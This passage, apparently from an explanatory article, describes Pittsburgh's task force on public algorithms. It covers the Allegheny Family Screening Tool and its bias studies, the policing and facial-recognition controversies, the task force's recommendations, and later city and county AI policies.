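In his reply, Peduto agreed that predictive policing could "exacerbate implicit bias and racial inequities". He also suggested that hot spots might benefit from social workers or outreach teams instead of traditional policing, much as residents had proposed in Homewood. His reply has the same date as the task force's letter, and Route Fifty repeated that date, but the task force later explained that he had misdated the reply and sent it on 20 June.

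The members never agreed on the merits of the program. Some were impressed by its results, while others had serious concerns about its data. But they all agreed that the lack of transparency and public accountability justified the suspension. Studying process let the task force take a position on an urgent question without first settling whether the program worked, but the same approach may favor a harmful system whose owners are open about it.

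### What a process review can miss

During the AFST's first year, for example, a technical fault caused the software to show screeners some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the decisions that followed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. According to DHS's review, they found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which the screeners had not seen, better than the incorrect ones on their screens. This is reassuring about the screeners, but a carefully reviewed tool had still given them wrong information about families. Chouldechova was a member of the task force, yet its account of the AFST does not mention the fault.

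The tool drew more criticism within two months of the task force's report, when the Associated Press published an investigation, carried by the Pulitzer Center, that questioned its reliability and raised concerns that it could worsen racial disparities. The investigation drew on research from a Carnegie Mellon team. According to Pitt Magazine, the main finding was that the algorithm had flagged a disproportionate number of Black families in its first year. DHS published a reply in May 2022 and, on an older version of its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, described several points in the article as inaccurate.

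The research was most likely a study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they found that the AFST's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. DHS's 2024 review lists the study in its references but does not discuss this result.

The review instead relies on studies that found smaller racial gaps after the AFST's introduction. Katherine Rittenhouse and two colleagues compared reports that received a score with reports that did not. They estimated that, among the highest-risk reports, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Both colleagues had helped develop the AFST, which is a reason for some caution. But in a randomized trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, the gap in investigations fell by half.

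Cheng and Rittenhouse could both be right, because they made different comparisons. Cheng's team compared the tool's recommendations with screeners' decisions, while Rittenhouse's team compared screeners' decisions before and after they had the tool. An algorithm can help its users narrow a gap in their decisions even if its own recommendations would produce a wider gap than those decisions do. The task force's test gives more weight to the comparison with earlier human decisions, which favors the AFST. Cheng's result is still a good reason to protect screeners' freedom to disagree with the tool, especially when a high score makes an investigation the default.

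The AFST has also raised concerns about disability discrimination. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reported that several people filed civil rights complaints about the tool in the fall of 2022. One complaint concerned the Hackneys, a couple with developmental disabilities who lost custody of their daughter after they took her to a hospital because she would not eat. Youth Today carried a later Associated Press report that the Justice Department was investigating whether the county's use of the tool discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups. The ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes two similar complaints, involving mental health conditions and addiction.

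The concern that the AFST discriminates against disabled parents is plausible because the tool uses behavioral health records. Complaints and investigations do not prove discrimination, however, and the Hackneys did not know whether the score had affected their case. The task force listed behavioral health records among the tool's data but did not discuss how their use might affect disabled parents. An algorithm audit could have checked whether families with disabled parents received higher scores than other families with similar outcomes.

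Despite DHS's openness, call screeners interviewed for a 2022 study by Anna Kawakami and colleagues did not know which data the AFST used or how it weighted them. Some reran the algorithm with slightly different information to work out what affected the score. DHS acknowledged this in its 2024 review and planned better training. It was less receptive to a study of 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, in which most responses were negative. DHS replied that the participants' concerns did not appear justified and that the researchers had not shown them the evidence of smaller racial gaps.

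An audit would not have settled everything either, because the AFST predicts removal from home, which is a court decision and only a rough substitute for harm to a child. DHS has argued that this outcome is reasonably independent of the agency, because a judge decides and lawyers represent every party. But a case normally reaches the judge only after DHS has investigated the family. If DHS investigates some families more readily than others, the model could predict removals accurately and still reproduce that pattern. Auditors would therefore need to compare its predictions with other outcomes, such as hospital injuries. DHS's 2024 review still listed evaluating the effect on child safety as a future task.

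DHS was still using the AFST in October 2026, according to its web page, which described the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "harm" without explaining that the model predicts removal. Earlier that year, Erin Dalton, who had led the county's work on the AFST, announced that she was leaving to join New York City's government. In an email to staff reported by PublicSource, she listed the use of predictive analytics in child protection among the department's accomplishments.

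## What the task force recommended and how the city and county responded

The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms wanted every local agency to be as open about its algorithms as DHS had tried to be about the AFST. Its seven recommendations do not bind the city or the county. Together, they form a procedure that starts when an agency first considers an algorithm and continues while the agency uses it.

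### How an agency would follow the recommendations

The agency would first judge how much harm the system could do, since a riskier system needs more consultation and outside scrutiny. The task force suggested doing this with a framework by Gretchen Greene, a Harvard fellow who also commented on the draft report. Greene defines risk as the chance that a system will seriously harm people because it is discriminatory, inaccurate, unfair or unexplained. The framework has five questions, and the table shows the answers for a phone app that detects potholes and a risk score that judges use in sentencing.

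| Question | Pothole app | Sentencing score |
|---|---|---|
| How much data about residents does it use? | Little or none | A medium to high amount |
| Can people keep their data out? | Yes, because they must opt in | No, and they may incriminate themselves |
| Does it use legally protected traits, such as race, or substitutes for them? | No | To a medium degree: race is not an input, but studies have found that results vary by race |
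| How serious is the worst harm? | Minimal | High, because the government directly takes liberty or property |
| How hard is it to challenge? | Easy, if people can report potholes another way | Hard |

If an app that detects potholes misses one, a driver can still call the city, but a defendant given a wrong score by a sentencing tool may spend longer in prison and have no practical way to dispute the score. Under the task force's approach, a city could therefore publish a description of the app and invite comments, but the sentencing tool would need much wider public involvement and independent reviews.

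The framework has no formula for combining the answers, and each agency rates its own system, so an agency that dislikes scrutiny has a reason to choose a low rating. To counter this, the task force encouraged agencies to consult the public about the rating too. The rating is debatable even for the pothole app, because volunteers' phones find potholes where the volunteers drive, and a city that relied on them could repair some neighborhoods' streets sooner than others.

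Next, the agency would tell the public and government leaders that it planned to develop, buy or use the system. The notice would explain the system's purpose, data, expected benefits and likely harms, how it would change the existing process, and whether anyone outside government was paying for it. Residents would then help decide whether to adopt the system. For higher-risk systems, the task force thought it was not enough to let residents submit comments.

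Boston's experience shows how consultation can fail. The city's public schools consulted families when they used an algorithm to plan bus routes and school start times. But according to task force member Ellen Goodman, the consultations never made clear how the new start times would change students' schedules, and the plan met strong opposition. Parents needed to know when their own child's school would start, and they could not learn that from a general explanation of the algorithm.

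The task force also called for third-party reviews of higher-risk systems. It recommended the three kinds that DHS had commissioned for the AFST: an ethical review, a process review and an impact evaluation. But it was inconsistent about which systems need them, since it later encouraged all three for "each algorithmic system". The narrower version is more sensible, because few agencies could justify paying for three reviews of a low-risk system such as a pothole app. The task force mentioned a data-science review only as an option.

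Agencies sometimes buy algorithms without realizing it, because vendors build them into other software. The task force wanted officials to check planned purchases for such algorithms. Pittsburgh's city council votes on every procurement contract after an agency has chosen the vendor, so the check would have to come before that vote to be useful to council members. The task force also advised agencies to insist on systems that outsiders can audit, keep ownership of government data, and limit vendors' claims of trade secrecy.

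The wording of this recommendation varies. In the executive summary, procurement processes "could include" a review. In the body of the report, the heading is an instruction to governments to "integrate" one, but the text under it uses "could" again. This looks more like loose editing than a disagreement among the members, but an agency that wanted to skip the review could quote the summary.

Once the agency had a system, it would publish an entry in an algorithm registry, with the information from the notice and the name of a contact. The task force suggested printed copies in library branches for people without internet access. After a year, a group inside or outside government would evaluate how well the whole scheme was working.

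None of these steps lets a person find out that an algorithm scored them, or appeal. A parent could learn from a registry that the AFST exists, but not what score it gave their family. The task force wrote elsewhere in the report that the public must be able to challenge such systems, but it did not make this a recommendation.

### Facial recognition and the JNET exemption

The remaining recommendation was to avoid facial recognition and related systems for the foreseeable future. The task force cited a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, in which three commercial systems misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women 20.8% to 34.7% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about police searches, because guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a face to a police database. The case of Robert Williams is more direct evidence. Detroit police arrested him in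 January 2020 and held him overnight after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The task force added that even accurate systems could lead to invasive surveillance.

Pittsburgh police had already used facial recognition. In June 2020 they identified a suspect from a Black Lives Matter protest through the Pennsylvania Justice Network (JNET), a state system that can search driver's license and prison photos. Yet the police bureau had a policy stating that it "does not use facial recognition software or programs".

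The city council responded in September 2020 with an ordinance on facial recognition and predictive policing. PublicSource reported that city agencies, including the police, must get the council's approval before they acquire or use either technology. In an emergency, the public safety director can authorize use for up to 90 days without a vote. The director must believe that only the technology can prevent or respond to imminent death, physical harm, or significant property damage or loss.

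The ordinance exempts JNET, the system the police had used. Eight council members voted for it and one abstained. Ricky Burgess, who voted for it, called it "a Pinocchio bill" because the city was using facial recognition through the state and could continue to. Davidson's *Mayor Peduto to sign legislation restricting facial recognition in Pittsburgh* also quotes him calling it "window dressing" for the Black community. Burgess did not want a complete ban, however, because he thought the police should be able to use facial recognition in felony cases.

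The ordinance did more than Burgess claimed, since the police would need the council's approval to buy a successor to the suspended hot spot program, but he was right about JNET. The bill's sponsor, Corey O'Connor, was not sure the city had the power to block JNET, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric facial recognition ban considered in Pittsburgh and enacted in Jackson, Mississippi*. The city probably can't control a state database, but the bureau's policy suggests that the city could at least restrict its own officers' use of it. The task force later called the exemption "troubling", partly because the bureau had disciplined officers for misusing JNET.

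In 2026 PublicSource reported that police use of facial recognition soon after the protests had violated bureau policy and city law. PublicSource did not name the software. If the law was the 2020 ordinance, the violation must have involved a different search from the one in June, which took place before the ordinance existed.

### Voluntary guidance or mandatory rules

The task force wrote that its recommendations might fall short and that the public might then support "more robust and mandatory regulation".

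Voluntary guidance has advantages. Agencies can start without waiting for legislation, and they can apply the task force's broad definition with common sense, whereas a legal duty would need a more precise one. Small governments may also struggle to comply with detailed rules. PublicSource reported that 81% of respondents to a 2026 Pitt Cyber survey of Pennsylvania officials, mostly from smaller municipalities, had no generative AI policy. Beth Schwanke told Pitt Magazine that she had imagined a more "heavy-handed" report, perhaps one that called for a ban, but that residents were more willing to accept algorithms than she had expected.

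The main argument for mandatory rules is that the agencies most in need of scrutiny are the least likely to volunteer for it. DHS was open about the AFST although no law required it, but the police were not open about the hot spot program. The JNET search also shows that an agency may ignore even its own policy. In Government Technology's *How Should Local Governments Approach AI and Algorithms?*, David Hickton said local governments faced few official limits on these systems, though residents could put pressure on elected officials.

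The case for some mandatory rules seems stronger, at least for high-risk systems. A law could require agencies to publish a notice and a registry entry, which would cost fairly little, and give them more freedom in how they consult residents.

### The registry that stayed a prototype

When the report came out, some task force members were already developing a prototype registry. *Considerations for Public Algorithmic Registries* (DiSalvo, Farzan and Gradeck, May 2023) gives the fullest description of what it might contain. Rosta Farzan, a member of the task force, and two coauthors examined public websites in New York City, Helsinki, Amsterdam and Seattle, along with published proposals for what governments should disclose.

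They suggested that each entry explain in plain language why the agency uses the algorithm and how it would make decisions otherwise. Entries could also include contracts, costs, staff training, the data, past audits and any lawsuits against the developer. The website could explain how to challenge a decision or correct a mistake, which would partly fill the gap in the task force's recommendations. The researchers were more cautious about publishing code, because people might use it to manipulate the system or expose private data.

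DiSalvo and colleagues recognized that collecting this much information could overwhelm agencies. New York City, where an executive order required public reporting, had started with limited information about each tool. Officials there recommended training staff and building on existing procedures, such as those for open data. DiSalvo and his colleagues suggested a similar two-tier system for Pittsburgh, with more detail for higher-risk algorithms. They also warned that disclosure would not make agencies accountable unless residents used the information and agencies shared power over decisions.

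Neither government appears to have built the registry. Pitt Cyber's web page on the project, *AI & Algorithmic Registries*, includes the paper and sketches of a user interface but no working site. In July 2026 Schwanke was still recommending a registry as one way for the county to be open with residents. Such a list is feasible for a county, since San Diego County's web page *Artificial intelligence* lists the AI systems in use and summarizes the county's AI policy.

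### What the city did

In the spring of 2023, a year after the report came out, Pittsburgh was taking it "under advisement" while developing a policy on algorithms. Chris Belasco, the city's chief data officer and a former member of the government advisory panel, told Pitt Magazine that the city's data governance committee had recently heard a presentation of the recommendations.

By then city employees had begun using ChatGPT and similar tools, which generate text or images. Andrew Hayhurst, the city's senior manager of innovation, later said this forced officials to decide whether to block the tools or regulate them. They drafted a policy in October 2023 and updated it the following February. In July 2024 the city described its rules to PublicSource but declined to share them. It then released the generative AI policy in response to a request under the state's Right-to-Know Law.

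PublicSource's managing editor, Rich Lord, reported that the policy barred employees from entering private city data into these tools or using them in ways that affected residents' rights or safety. Employees also could not rely on them for facts, decisions or incident reports, and had to disclose and log every use.

Heidi Norman, the city's performance and innovation director, said in 2024 that the task force's recommendations had been helpful, which is the best evidence that the task force influenced the city. The city also drew on a template from the Government AI Coalition, a group of public agencies founded by San Jose, California. PublicSource's account does not trace any particular rule to the task force. The closest match is a separate internal policy on algorithms, which Norman said focused on asking vendors what their software does. Some city departments were using algorithms to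 recommend job applicants, and Norman wanted to understand any biases in them. The city's data governance charter had already promised "bias-free utilization of computational algorithms" before the task force reported.

The city updated its generative AI policy in 2025 and made Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat the recommended tool, because the data stay within the city's Microsoft system. In 2026 its press secretary said the city had focused on familiarizing staff with the guidelines rather than publishing them. By July it was testing a "Citybot" to help residents file requests. There is no evidence that the task force's report, which preceded these changes, led to them.

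The police remained the hardest part of city government to learn about. In 2026 the public safety department did not answer PublicSource's questions about which AI tools the police used or whether a policy covered them. The company Marinus Analytics said the department had used its software since 2015 to search online sex ads for evidence of trafficking. The task force's list of local systems, which it said was incomplete, did not include this software. The company's cofounder argued that too much disclosure could teach traffickers how to avoid detection. That is a fair reason to withhold some technical details, but a registry could still list the tool and its purpose.

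Pittsburgh's public housing authority was meanwhile preparing to use AI for something more sensitive than office work. Hakas (2025), in *More Pa. government agencies are turning to AI. Critics say that’s risky*, reported that the authority was finalizing a contract for software to help process tenants' recertifications. It had approved about $160,000 and hoped to cut processing times by up to half. Greene's framework puts decisions about entitlements near the high-risk end, so the software could need third-party reviews if it affects who keeps their housing, but much less scrutiny if it only sorts paperwork.

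### What the county did

Allegheny County moved more slowly than the city but was more willing to publish its rules. In 2024 it blocked generative AI programs on its computers while a working group wrote a policy. The county planned to address generative AI first and other kinds of AI later. In August 2025 it still hoped to finish the policy that year. By December, the county's public web page *Employment and HR-Related Policies* linked to it.

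The policy's title and description refer only to generative AI, not to predictive models such as the AFST. Schwanke warned in 2024 that excitement over generative AI might distract governments from "the other types of AI that are already impacting residents' lives". In July 2026 county manager John Fournier said the county was also preparing an AI operations manual for staff and expected to publish it within a few months.

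The task force's influence on county policy is harder to document than its influence on city policy. Schwanke was advising the county by 2026, but no county official is on record crediting the 2022 report. The county could also have found similar advice elsewhere. The National Association of Counties' *Key AI Issues Facing US Counties* (2026) recommended three levels of risk and a registry of all AI systems. It also advised counties to register free tools and the personal accounts that staff use for work, which a check on purchases would miss.
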